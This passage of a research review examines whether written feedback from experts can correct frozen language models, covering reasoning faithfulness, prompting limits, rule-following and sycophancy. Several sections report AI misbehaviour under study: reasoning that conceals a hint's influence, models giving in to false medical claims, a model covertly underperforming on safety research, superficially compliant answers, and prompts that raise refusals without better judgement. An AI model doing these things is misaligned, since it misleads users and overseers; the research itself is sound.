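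An early system gave feedback on the steps of an argument rather than on its conclusion. Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, trained a small model to act as a critic. A program planted known errors in correct reasoning, and the critic learned to name them in comments such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". In most of their experiments, the researchers also fine-tuned the generator, the model that wrote the reasoning, so those results do not concern frozen models. They did leave GPT-3.5's weights unchanged:

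| Share correct, GPT-3.5 | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for school mathematics problems | 64.1% | 67.3% |
| Answers to those problems | 67.1% | 70.6% |
| Steps in artificial logic puzzles | 14.3% | 21.1% |
| Conclusions of those puzzles | 40.6% | 42.1% |

When GPT-3.5 criticised its own work on the mathematics problems, its answers reached 67.6% at best, so the trained critic added something the model could not supply itself. But on the logic puzzles, the steps improved by 6.8 points and the conclusions by only 1.5. Paul and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 either did not use the steps or failed to draw the right conclusion from them. The scoring also counted a step as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, which may explain some of the gap.

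In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could find a mistake separately from whether they could correct it. Google's PaLM 2 worked through five kinds of problem, and people marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one (for one kind, a program did most of the marking). GPT-4, the best of the five models tested at finding mistakes, correctly located the mistake or reported that there was none 52.9% of the time.

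The researchers then had PaLM 2 go back to the marked step, write a different one and continue from there. The only feedback the model received was the point where it had to restart, with no written comment. For comparison, they also had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

| Share of wrong answers that became right | Restart at the mistake | Restart at a random step |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
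| Tracking objects that people swap | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Retrying from an arbitrary point produced about half as many corrections as retrying from the known location of the mistake. Written steps and answers can also be only loosely connected. In logical deduction, 294 of the 300 solutions contained a mistake, yet 45 of the 300 reached the right answer, so at least 39 right answers followed flawed reasoning. Redoing the faulty step on this task made 11.4% of the previously right answers wrong.

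These models are old, and pointing out a mistake helps less when a model can find it unaided. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions, even when given the correct solution. But in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Flash repaired most planted errors without feedback. Even a model that sees the right steps may fail to carry them out, as the solvers did in base-16 multiplication.

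### Does the written reasoning show where the answer came from?

Reasoning models write out their working, often called thinking, before they answer. An expert who reads this text may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and they test this in several ways.

One method is to ask a model a question with and without a misleading hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether its text mentions the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 influenced answers from 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the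 answers would have missed the influence about two-thirds of the time.

Such percentages depend on the method used to judge whether a model has acknowledged a hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the reasoning as faithful, while a combination of pattern matching and other models classified 82.6% as faithful. The two methods disagreed most about hints that encouraged the model to agree with someone. Models also acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. An expert's opinion, given as feedback, is also a form of social pressure. If the lawyer writes "I believe she can still sue", the model may adopt her conclusion and argue for it without mentioning her.

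Another method is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. For a question q, an answer a and steps s₁ to sₙ, a simple measure of the effect of step n is

effect = p(a | q, s₁, …, sₙ) − p(a | q, s₁, …, s′ₙ)

where s′ₙ is the altered step. Suppose the model gives "she can still sue" a probability of 0.9 after writing that time runs from the breach, and 0.2 when researchers replace "breach" with "signing". The effect is 0.7. If the probability stays at 0.9, the sentence made no difference at that point. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) rates steps on a similar principle, by how far an intervention on the computation behind a step changes the model's confidence in its answer.

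*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changing one reasoning step had no meaningful effect on the final answer in the vast majority of cases, even when the step was important, because the model could recover the answer from the rest of its reasoning. An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the step was irrelevant. Similarly, when an expert corrects one sentence, the same error may remain elsewhere in the reasoning and still affect the answer.

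In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), final answers mostly survived edits to the models' reasoning, but inserting random text often made the reasoning more than 50% longer. Paraphrasing instead shortened the reasoning by about 60% in most models and made them less robust, apparently because the paraphrase expressed less doubt and the models stopped too early. An expert who tells a model to reason in a more confident style might cause the same problem.

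Researchers can also cut the reasoning short, as *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) did with eight open-weight models on seven benchmarks, at late steps that a detector had flagged as empty. These steps were mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, written after the model had settled on its answer, but on tasks that needed more computation they contributed to the result. Comments on a model's reasoning are therefore more likely to address the source of an error in a long dosage calculation than in a quick yes-or-no judgement.

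Written reasoning can steer an answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted a sentence into a model's thinking, for example that it should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The insertions affected the output, but the models did not disclose this when asked. Asking a model why it changed its answer is therefore a poor way to find out whether it used an expert's comment.

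Some errors are present before any reasoning appears. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that models judging sources gave weight to scientific-sounding descriptions of methods but hardly reacted to impossible statistics. The same happened in all four models tested both with and without thinking, and replacing valid statistics with impossible ones never moved the study's main score by more than 0.03. If a doctor disagrees with a model's trust in a clinical trial, criticising its written justification may accomplish little. She would do better to have the model or a program recalculate the trial's figures.

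None of these experiments used experts' comments, and several covered only open-weight models. They still give an expert good reason to look for mistakes in a model's visible reasoning without treating it as proof of what caused them. She can correct a false step by stating the right rule, then change a fact that the rule depends on and see whether the answer changes. The same test is worth running when the reasoning has no visible error.

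### What a prompt can make a fixed network do

How far a correction can alter a model's computation is partly a mathematical question. Today's language models are transformers, which combine information through attention. At each position in the text, an attention layer gives the tokens weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of what they contribute.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, analysed a method that is stronger than writing instructions. In prefix-tuning, an optimiser places vectors of its own choosing before the text at every layer, whereas words can supply only the vectors that the network assigns to them. Anything a prefix cannot do is therefore also impossible for a prompt in words. If a prefix takes a share α of the attention at position i, the attention to token j and the layer's output become

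A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − α) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − α) tᵢ + αv

where v comes from the prefix and does not depend on the rest of the text. Suppose a layer gives 60% of its attention to the signing date and 30% to the breach date. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves them with 30% and 15%, so the signing date still counts for twice as much. Fine-tuning could reverse the order.

Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the consequences with very small transformers. Fine-tuning taught a model that sorted numbers in ascending order to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix achieved 0%. Another model had learned four tasks, but its input did not indicate which one to perform. Adding a prefix made it perform the chosen task with 90–98% accuracy. In a larger network, a prefix combined two learned skills, sorting and adding one, with 93% accuracy, but reached only 1% on a task that required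 counting repeated numbers. They conclude that prompts can bring out and combine existing skills but cannot teach entirely new ones. However, the formula applies to a single layer. In a deeper network, a prefix can change what later layers attend to, though in more limited ways than fine-tuning can.

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar view through probability. An ideal predictor treats the prompt as evidence about which of the tasks from its training it now faces:

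P(task | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | task) × P(task)

A prompt cannot raise the probability of a task that training gave zero probability. The researchers trained small networks on coins with every possible bias. An optimised prefix could adapt them to one coin with a bias of 0.2, but not to a coin equally likely to have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8. Flips in the prompt narrow the prediction to a single bias, and equal numbers of heads and tails suggest a fair coin. Changing the weights could solve this problem. The researchers note that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to the largest models.

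Other proofs seem to show that prompts have no such limits. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that a prefix can make a single attention head approximate any continuous function. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, proved that one transformer can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, showed that even a one-layer network with random weights can approximate a wide class of smooth functions. On the other side, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that prompts made of ordinary tokens cannot solve every task. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions:

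| Result | What the prompt is | Which network | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues, 2023 | Optimised vectors | An already trained one | Bring out and combine learned skills |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tokens | An ideal predictor | Select a task covered in training |
| Petrov and colleagues, 2024 | Optimised vectors | One with suitable weights | Approximate any continuous function |
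| Qiu and colleagues | Tokens that encode a program | One built to run such programs | Compute any computable function |
| Hsu and Lai | Vectors calculated for one function | Almost any random one-layer network | Approximate that function |
| Yu and colleagues | Tokens, with limited length | Any fixed one | Solve some tasks but not all |

Qiu and colleagues describe a transformer that works like a computer, running the prompt as its program, though nobody has shown that ordinary training produces such a network. It has to write out its intermediate steps. Without them, a transformer of this kind cannot even determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. This is a reason to expect that written reasoning is sometimes part of how a model reaches its answer.

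Hsu and Lai don't need special weights, but their prompt contains the solution in another form. Its vectors encode sample values of the target function, and the network averages the values nearest to the request. The request is a single token, so attention has no parts to shift between. Sorting ten numbers in a new order requires attention to shift between the numbers, which is why the prefix failed at that task.

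A further limit on steering a model with words is that there are fewer short prompts than possible behaviours. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3 one-token prompts but 3³ = 27 ways to assign a one-token reply to each one-token request, so most assignments have no one-token prompt that produces them. Longer prompts offer more combinations, but Yu and colleagues show that an extremely long prompt can overwhelm the question's influence on the answer. They also show that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little influence on the answer's later parts. These are worst-case results about extreme lengths, and they don't show that a hospital's system prompt is near either limit.

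Yu and colleagues also calculate how many examples N guarantee that a prompt's success rate on them will be within ε of its rate on new cases, with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

Here L is the prompt length and T is the vocabulary size. For a prompt of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, N is about 945,000. N is this large because the guarantee covers every possible prompt of that length, including one that an optimiser chose to suit the examples. A held-out test needs far fewer cases because they aren't used to choose the prompt.

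The lawyer's correction is well within what the theory allows. A capable model can already add six years to a date, and her rule only has to make it use the right date. A professional method that the model has never learned to carry out is much harder to convey in a prompt.

### Lessons in the context and lessons in the weights

A frozen model can get better at new problems, but only while the lesson is in its context. For example, MANANA's rules let a model apply local prescribing practice to new patients. Training with feedback can produce an improvement that remains when the feedback is removed. REFINER's smallest generator wrote 34.1% of equations correctly after ordinary fine-tuning. After training with feedback, it wrote 39.8% correctly without the critic and 47.2% with the critic's feedback.

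Models sometimes generalise better from information in their context than from the same information trained into their weights. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two by giving models the same information either in the context or through fine-tuning, then testing them on questions that required various kinds of generalisation. It used newly constructed datasets so that models could not rely on what they already knew. Fine-tuning sometimes led to surprisingly narrow learning.

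Suppose a hospital adopts a new drug and a pharmacist notes that the kidneys clear it. A model with the note in its context may readily infer that it should check kidney function before stating a dose. A model trained on the note might repeat the fact when asked but still state a dose without checking. Researchers improved generalisation by having models draw inferences from the material in context and adding these to the training data. The same approach would suit expert feedback, with the pharmacist checking the inferences before anyone trains on them.

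*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that a transformer can take only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is. Below that limit, the number of separate items it can memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. A few rules with many consequences therefore make better use of the prompt than a long list of unrelated facts.

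Training can overwrite what a model already knows, and putting feedback in the context instead avoids this. In the sorting experiment by Petrov and colleagues, the network's accuracy at sorting in ascending order fell from 91% to 0% after it was fine-tuned to sort in descending order.

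## Can written feedback make a model follow ethical and professional rules?

Professional rules sometimes forbid an answer that the model could give correctly. Suppose a user asks a mental health service's chatbot whether she can stop taking her antidepressant, and the chatbot explains how to reduce the dose. A therapist who reviews the conversation objects that the advice may be accurate in general, but the chatbot doesn't know why the doctor prescribed the drug or what happened the last time the user stopped. The service adds a rule to the system prompt: "Do not advise anyone to start, stop or change a psychiatric medicine. Refer them to the person who prescribed it."

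A claim that the model now complies could mean any of four things:

| Level of compliance | How to test it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model can state the rule | Ask what it should do when someone wants to change their medicine |
| 2. It follows the rule on ordinary requests | A user asks whether to stop taking sertraline, an antidepressant |
| 3. It follows the rule when a user pushes against it | The user replies that her doctor is away and she needs an answer today |
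| 4. It follows the rule in cases the rule did not foresee | A user on sertraline asks how much St John's wort to take. This is a herbal remedy, but the combination can be dangerous, so the therapist's reason still applies |

A model that can state a rule may still break it. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026), simulated users set a lasting rule, such as always answering in three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. The researchers then asked the model to restate the rule in one copy of the conversation and gave it a new request to which the rule applied in another. Seven models followed the rule and completed the request 62.4% to 100% of the time. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still state the rule it had broken. One weak model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for many of the failures, but without it the figure was still 84.4%.

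### Checking each answer against written principles

If a model knows a rule but doesn't apply it, making it compare its draft with the rule may help, as it did with Roleplay-doh's simulated patients. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, tested this with a method that leaves the weights unchanged:

1. **Conditioning.** The model reads a list of principles, called a constitution, together with the request, and drafts an answer.
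2. **Self-evaluation.** It scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If no score is below 3, the user receives the draft.
3. **Critique.** Otherwise, the model explains where the draft falls short.
4. **Revision.** It rewrites the answer with the critique in view.

The researchers wrote the principles, and each model criticised its own drafts, so no domain expert gave feedback. They used 1,000 prompts from two collections that include attempts to provoke harmful answers, with a different constitution for each collection. The baseline was the draft from step 1, whose prompt already contained the principles, so the comparison measures what the checking added. GPT-4.1 scored every answer on every principle, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

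| Constitution and model | Average score, draft | Average score, Reflect | Violations, draft | Violations, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 principles, GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.55 | 4.65 | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| 12 principles, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2.90 | 4.16 | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| 12 principles, Mistral 7B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 10 principles, GPT-4.1 Mini | 4.22 | 4.60 | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| 10 principles, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3.94 | 4.41 | 16.9% | 6.0% |
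| 10 principles, Mistral 7B | 3.96 | 4.18 | 13.8% | 7.7% |

GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on the 12 principles rose by only 0.1, but its violations fell by more than half. When most answers are already good, fixing the rare failures barely changes the average. The violation rate is more useful for a service with a referral rule, where those failures matter most.

Bell and colleagues say Reflect prevents rare but significant violations, but "significant" means a low score, which need not involve any harm. They chose principles that the models had not been trained to follow, including gentle humour and references to American history. In one example, a user asked how to cause psychological harm through online trolling. The model's draft declined and suggested ways to encourage empathy, but the model gave it 1 out of 5 for humour and added a joke about trolls in the revision. The experiment is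 good evidence that models can be made to follow unfamiliar written rules more often, but much weaker evidence that their answers became safer. Neither constitution in the table included a rule about referral.

Reflect used five times as many tokens as the baseline on the 12 principles. On a more familiar constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it used 3.7 times as many, and violations fell only from 0.27% to 0.20%. A method adapted from an earlier system, Self-Refine, reduced violations of the 12 principles to 1.4% but used 28 times as many tokens as the baseline. The extra tokens could be justified where a single violation is dangerous. On the familiar constitution, however, this method's violation rate (0.53%) was higher than that of the unrevised drafts.

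The researchers also replaced harmlessness with "harmfulness" in that constitution. The model became more combative in tone but still did not comply with the truly harmful requests, so the written principle did not override its training. This is reassuring, but it also suggests that a legitimate professional rule may be hard to establish if it conflicts with a model's training.

### Criticism based on law, ethics and psychology

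Principles can also come from established theories. In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) had six models answer each question as a helpful assistant, then criticise their own answer as a critic and give a final answer. The critic's instructions drew on legal concepts such as precedent and standards of evidence, on ethical theories, or on psychological ideas such as cognitive bias and overconfidence. A simpler version only asked the model to reflect.

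The tests consisted of 1,100 questions about social stereotypes, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and 480 harmful requests. The table shows how accuracy changed from draft to final answer under the psychological version, and how often the final answers complied with harmful requests under the simple and ethical versions.

| Model | Stereotype questions, psychological | Misconceptions, psychological | Complied with harmful requests, simple | Complied with harmful requests, ethical |
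|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.3% → 89.4% | 76.9% → 80.3% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 90.0% → 83.9% | 67.1% → 73.2% | 29.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 12B | 88.0% → 88.1% | 65.7% → 67.7% | 36.3% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.0% → 90.9% | 79.3% → 81.3% | 28.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 88.8% → 89.3% | 74.5% → 79.1% | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 92.2% → 91.6% | 69.2% → 70.9% | 52.3% | 20.1% |

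The psychological critic was sceptical of everything. This helped when the draft repeated a popular mistake, but it also led the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones. One question described two neighbours, an unemployed person with low vision and an engineer at a technology company who wears glasses, and asked which of them works as a developer. The model correctly chose the engineer. As critic, it objected that not all engineers are developers and changed the answer to "Cannot be determined". With this method, Gemma 27B replaced 126 correct answers to the stereotype questions with wrong ones, 122 of them with "Cannot be determined".

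On harmful requests, final answers were about 4 to 32 percentage points safer under every theory than under simple reflection. The largest gap, for GPT-4o mini, is partly an artefact, because the figures leave out answers that ignored the required format, and nearly all of those were refusals. With them included, GPT-4o mini complied with about 16% of the requests under the ethical version and 36% under the simple one, a gap of 20 points.

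The improvement from draft to final answer is an even less reliable measure of benefit. Under the ethical version, DeepSeek-V3's compliance fell from 73% in the draft to 9% in the final answer. But only 32% of its drafts under the simple version had complied, so the ethical instructions seem to have made the first draft much worse, perhaps because the model relied on the critic for caution.

### Better judgement or more refusals?

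All 480 requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have had a perfect score. A rule can make a model refuse more often without making it any better at recognising when to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two using signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

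d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes safe from unsafe requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily.

Suppose the chatbot at first refuses 80% of the requests it should refuse and 10% of those it should answer. Then d′ ≈ 2.12 and c ≈ 0.22. After the service adds a rule, the chatbot refuses 90% and 20% respectively. A test that contained only unsafe requests would show an improvement from 80% to 90%. But d′ is still 2.12, so the chatbot is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and c has fallen to −0.22 because it now refuses more of both.

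Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern across 13 models and eight types of system prompt. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, but only 8% of that in d′. d′ depended far more on the model than on the prompt. Every model refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. More specific wording also made models more willing to refuse, but did not reliably improve their judgement.

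The evidence on the strongest models is limited, because GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each tested on only 28 to 30 requests. The prompts also gave general instructions, such as to decline anything that could enable physical harm. A therapist can add information the model may not use by itself, for example that a question about a herbal remedy can really be about medication. A rule based on this might improve d′, but a service can only find out by also testing requests the chatbot should answer, such as what sertraline is for.

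### Long conversations and users who insist

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models followed rules over 50 turns. The rules came from real users and covered style and format, such as never using pronouns. With one rule, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first and last turns. It fell by 38% with three rules from the start and by 63% with rules added one at a time. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, accuracy fell by up to 12% with a single rule or with rules that were occasionally replaced, but by 40% when rules were added one at a time.

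Zhu and Yuan found almost no decline, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Their conversations were much shorter and most of their models were stronger, so the two results are compatible. In *SEQUOR*, accuracy returned to its initial level whenever a new rule replaced the old one, which suggests that recently stated rules have more influence. *DIAL* (2026) attributes the drift to attention to an instruction declining as the conversation gets longer. Repeating the referral rule shortly before each answer is an easy precaution, although these results come from rules of style and may not apply exactly to rules of conduct.

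Users may also ask for something that a system prompt forbids. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations on such conflicts, including rules about permitted topics and confidential information. On average, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time. Overall scores, which also covered conflicting instructions hidden in tool output, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%, so the choice of model matters. The researchers work for a company that sells AI security.

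Each of those tests had a single user message, so the average is probably too optimistic for conversations in which the user keeps insisting. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, found that three open-weight models answered safely 85–100% of the time on the first turn, but only 15–44% by turn 101 of a conversation with a persistently hostile user. That study used just two harmful prompts and no written rules.

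A model is also more likely to break a rule at least once in a longer conversation, even if its violation rate per reply stays the same. If it breaks a rule in 2% of its replies, independently, the chance of at least one violation in 50 replies is about 64%. For example, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users. Grok-4.7, its best-performing model in full conversations, violated at least one check in 32% of opening replies and 39% of conversations. A service should therefore report violations per conversation as well as per reply.

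### From a general instruction to unforeseen cases

No list of rules can cover every case, so the chatbot must also apply a rule's purpose where the wording gives no guidance. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) provided the earliest encouraging evidence. The Anthropic team added one sentence to questions about social stereotypes: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The sentence did not define bias or comment on particular answers. In a model with 175 billion weights, it reduced a measure of stereotyping by about 43%. When the model also wrote out how to avoid bias before answering, the measure fell by 84%. The model had evidently learned a concept of bias in training that it could apply across nine kinds of stereotype.

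Written instructions could also overcorrect a model's bias. In another experiment, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. Without special instructions, the model was 3% less likely to recommend Black students than white students. When it was told to ignore race and wrote out its reasoning, it was 7% more likely to recommend Black students. Ganguli and colleagues point out that some people might want this result as a remedy for past injustice, but it doesn't follow the instruction.

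They found the ability only in models with at least 22 billion weights, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) later reported it in smaller models.

Later work questioned whether models recognise what is wrong with their answers. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, argue that the correction is superficial. When they repeatedly asked Mistral 7B to make its text less toxic, its toxicity scores fell. But in 87% of 300 cases the model responded in much the same way, typically keeping the offensive phrase and adding milder text after it. In one example, it repeated a footballer's description of her opponents as "a bunch of cowards" and added that many people had found the remark insensitive. The researchers also measured toxicity and bias in the network's hidden states, the numbers passed between its layers, and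 found that the instructions changed them only slightly.

The behavioural evidence is stronger than the internal evidence. A model may need to represent a stereotype to avoid it, so traces of bias in its hidden states don't prove that the correction was shallow. When the researchers put the right answer in the prompt, the model answered every question correctly, but the traces remained.

*Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested recognition more directly. The researchers took cases in which small models had corrected a stereotyped answer and asked the models whether a text stereotyped a particular group. The models were right in 63% to 67% of cases, on a yes/no question where guessing would often succeed. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports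 that models did not use outside feedback on moral questions effectively either, which more directly challenges correction by experts.

The main reply is that a superficial change can still be dependable. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated the instruction in every round and found that performance improved and then settled, within about six rounds for toxic text. They think the instruction activates moral concepts the model already has, which makes its answers less variable. But the effect depended on the instruction, and an immoral instruction given partway through quickly reversed the internal change.

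The chatbot's understanding of why it should refer the user matters for the question about St John's wort, because the chatbot has to notice that a rule about psychiatric medicines is relevant to a herbal remedy. It hardly matters for the ordinary question about sertraline. The experiments that suggest correction is shallow mostly used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and much stronger models may do better.

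### Answers that only look compliant

Suppose the chatbot tells a user how to halve her dose and ends with "Please talk to your prescriber before making any changes." This answer breaks the rule, but a reviewer who checks only for a referral would pass it. It resembles Mistral's corrections, which added acceptable text and left the problem in place.

Automatic judges can make the same mistake. Bell and colleagues think their judge probably favoured answers that mentioned each principle explicitly, even though compliance doesn't require this. They checked the judge against 50 people recruited online, who agreed with it about violations 89% of the time for one constitution and 81% for the other. People agreed with each other about as often. But a disagreement rate of 11–19% is large compared with violation rates of 2–8%, so the judge could have missed or wrongly reported many violations. The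 people were not professionals, and a therapist might notice bad advice that both they and the judge would accept.

A model can also do less than it appears to. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. A model could similarly appear to follow a professional rule by giving a referral too vague for the user to act on.

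A held-out test is more informative if it includes similarly worded cases that call for different behaviour. The therapist could include both the question about taking St John's wort with sertraline, which calls for a referral, and a question about what St John's wort is, which doesn't. She could add a case in which the user insists, and repeat both questions late in a long conversation. She should read each answer in full. Other therapists may disagree about the right behaviour for some pairs, as the experts who wrote policies with PolicyPad sometimes did. The service then has to settle what the rule requires before it can measure whether the model follows it.

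## What happens when experts are wrong, disagree or state a rule too broadly?

Written feedback works best when it is sound. But a paediatrician can misremember which drugs the kidneys clear, two therapists can want opposite changes to the same answer, and a sensible rule can be worded so broadly that it affects answers it wasn't meant for. Even good rules cause problems when there are more than the model can follow at once.

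### Wrong corrections from a confident expert

Suppose the dosing model correctly asks about a child's kidneys, and a doctor mistakenly replies that the question is unnecessary because the liver clears this drug. The model should keep the question and explain why. Dropping it would show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers call sycophancy regressive when the model moves to a wrong answer and progressive when it moves to a right one. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this distinction to work from 2025.

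*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) measured the regressive kind in medicine. The study used 500 questions from a collection based on US government health websites. A model wrote a plausible false claim about each question, and a licensed physician checked the claims. Five open-weight models answered the questions, and whenever an answer was right, a scripted user insisted on the false claim. The script presented this user as a physician, a nurse, a medical student or a layperson, so no real expert gave the feedback.

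| Share of right answers abandoned | "Layperson" objects | "Physician" objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 7.4% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.8% | 20.8% |
| All five | 5.1% | 9.0% |

After adjustment for differences between questions and models, the odds of a model giving in were 2.62 times as high for a claimed physician as for a layperson. Putting the verified answer in the system prompt only slightly reduced the share of objections that the models gave in to, from 7.8% to 6.3%.

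Citing invented guidelines made the models more likely to accept a false claim when the claim came with the original question. But when the user cited them in a later objection, the models gave in less often (5.7%, compared with 8.7% for an objection with no source). Ping and colleagues suggest that a model which has already answered can use more of its reasoning to examine the objection.

Newer models also give in, though some much less often. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), nine models acted as clinicians while a patient pressed a mistaken belief about the diagnosis over three turns. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers invented, Gemma 3 27B adopted the belief in 50% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The last two still sometimes adopted other mistaken beliefs. Eight of the nine models were easier to sway when the belief was closer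 to the correct diagnosis, and an expert's mistakes are likely to be plausible in the same way.

Neither study tested correct objections, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score in both and still be useless to an expert who was right. A second source is needed to show how models respond to correct objections. The top row of this table comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues' test of Qwen3-8B on planted errors, and the bottom row is the average for Ping's five models.

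| | Model accepts the objection | Model does not |
|---|---|---|
| The objection is right | 77.9% (error fixed) | 22.1% (error remains) |
| The objection is wrong | 7.0% (right answer lost) | 93.0% (right answer kept) |

The rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't describe any single system, but they can illustrate the trade-off. Let r be the chance that an objection is right, a the share of right objections the model accepts, and b the share of wrong ones. The chance that the answer is right afterwards is

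r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − b)

By this calculation, the model would be right 84% of the time with an expert whose objections are right 60% of the time, while a model that always obeyed would be right only 60% of the time. With an expert who is right 90% of the time, the model would be right 79% of the time and the obedient model 90%. The two do equally well when the expert is right about 81% of the time. Above that, resisting corrections lowers accuracy, and the loss is largest with the best experts. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but in dosing some errors do more harm than others.

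*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives the top mark only to a model that neither gives in nor becomes rigid, and that explains the clinical basis for its disagreement. A hospital could test for this by mixing deliberately wrong corrections with right ones.

Checking a correction before storing it matters even more, because a false rule in the system prompt affects every user rather than misleading one person, as a sycophantic reply does, and the model is supposed to obey its system prompt. A second clinician could compare each proposed rule with a published source. Leaving the expert's title out of the comment might also make the model less deferential, but it could make good corrections less effective too, and we can't tell from Ping's experiment whether it would.

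### Experts who disagree

Clinicians may disagree with each other. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, includes 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Chance could explain much of the agreement in the other 77.5%, because the physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, and two people answering at random in those proportions would agree in about 65% of cases. Adjusted for chance, agreement is only about 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect. OpenAI, using a different calculation, reports agreement of 55% to 75%, and GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

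Physicians disagreed most often (30%) over whether the model should have sought more information, which is what the kidney rule is about. Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Physicians split in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked important facts or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine itself had no clear answer. Two experts who disagree may have assumed different facts about the patient, so this is worth checking before asking them to settle their differences. Most disagreement would remain, though, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

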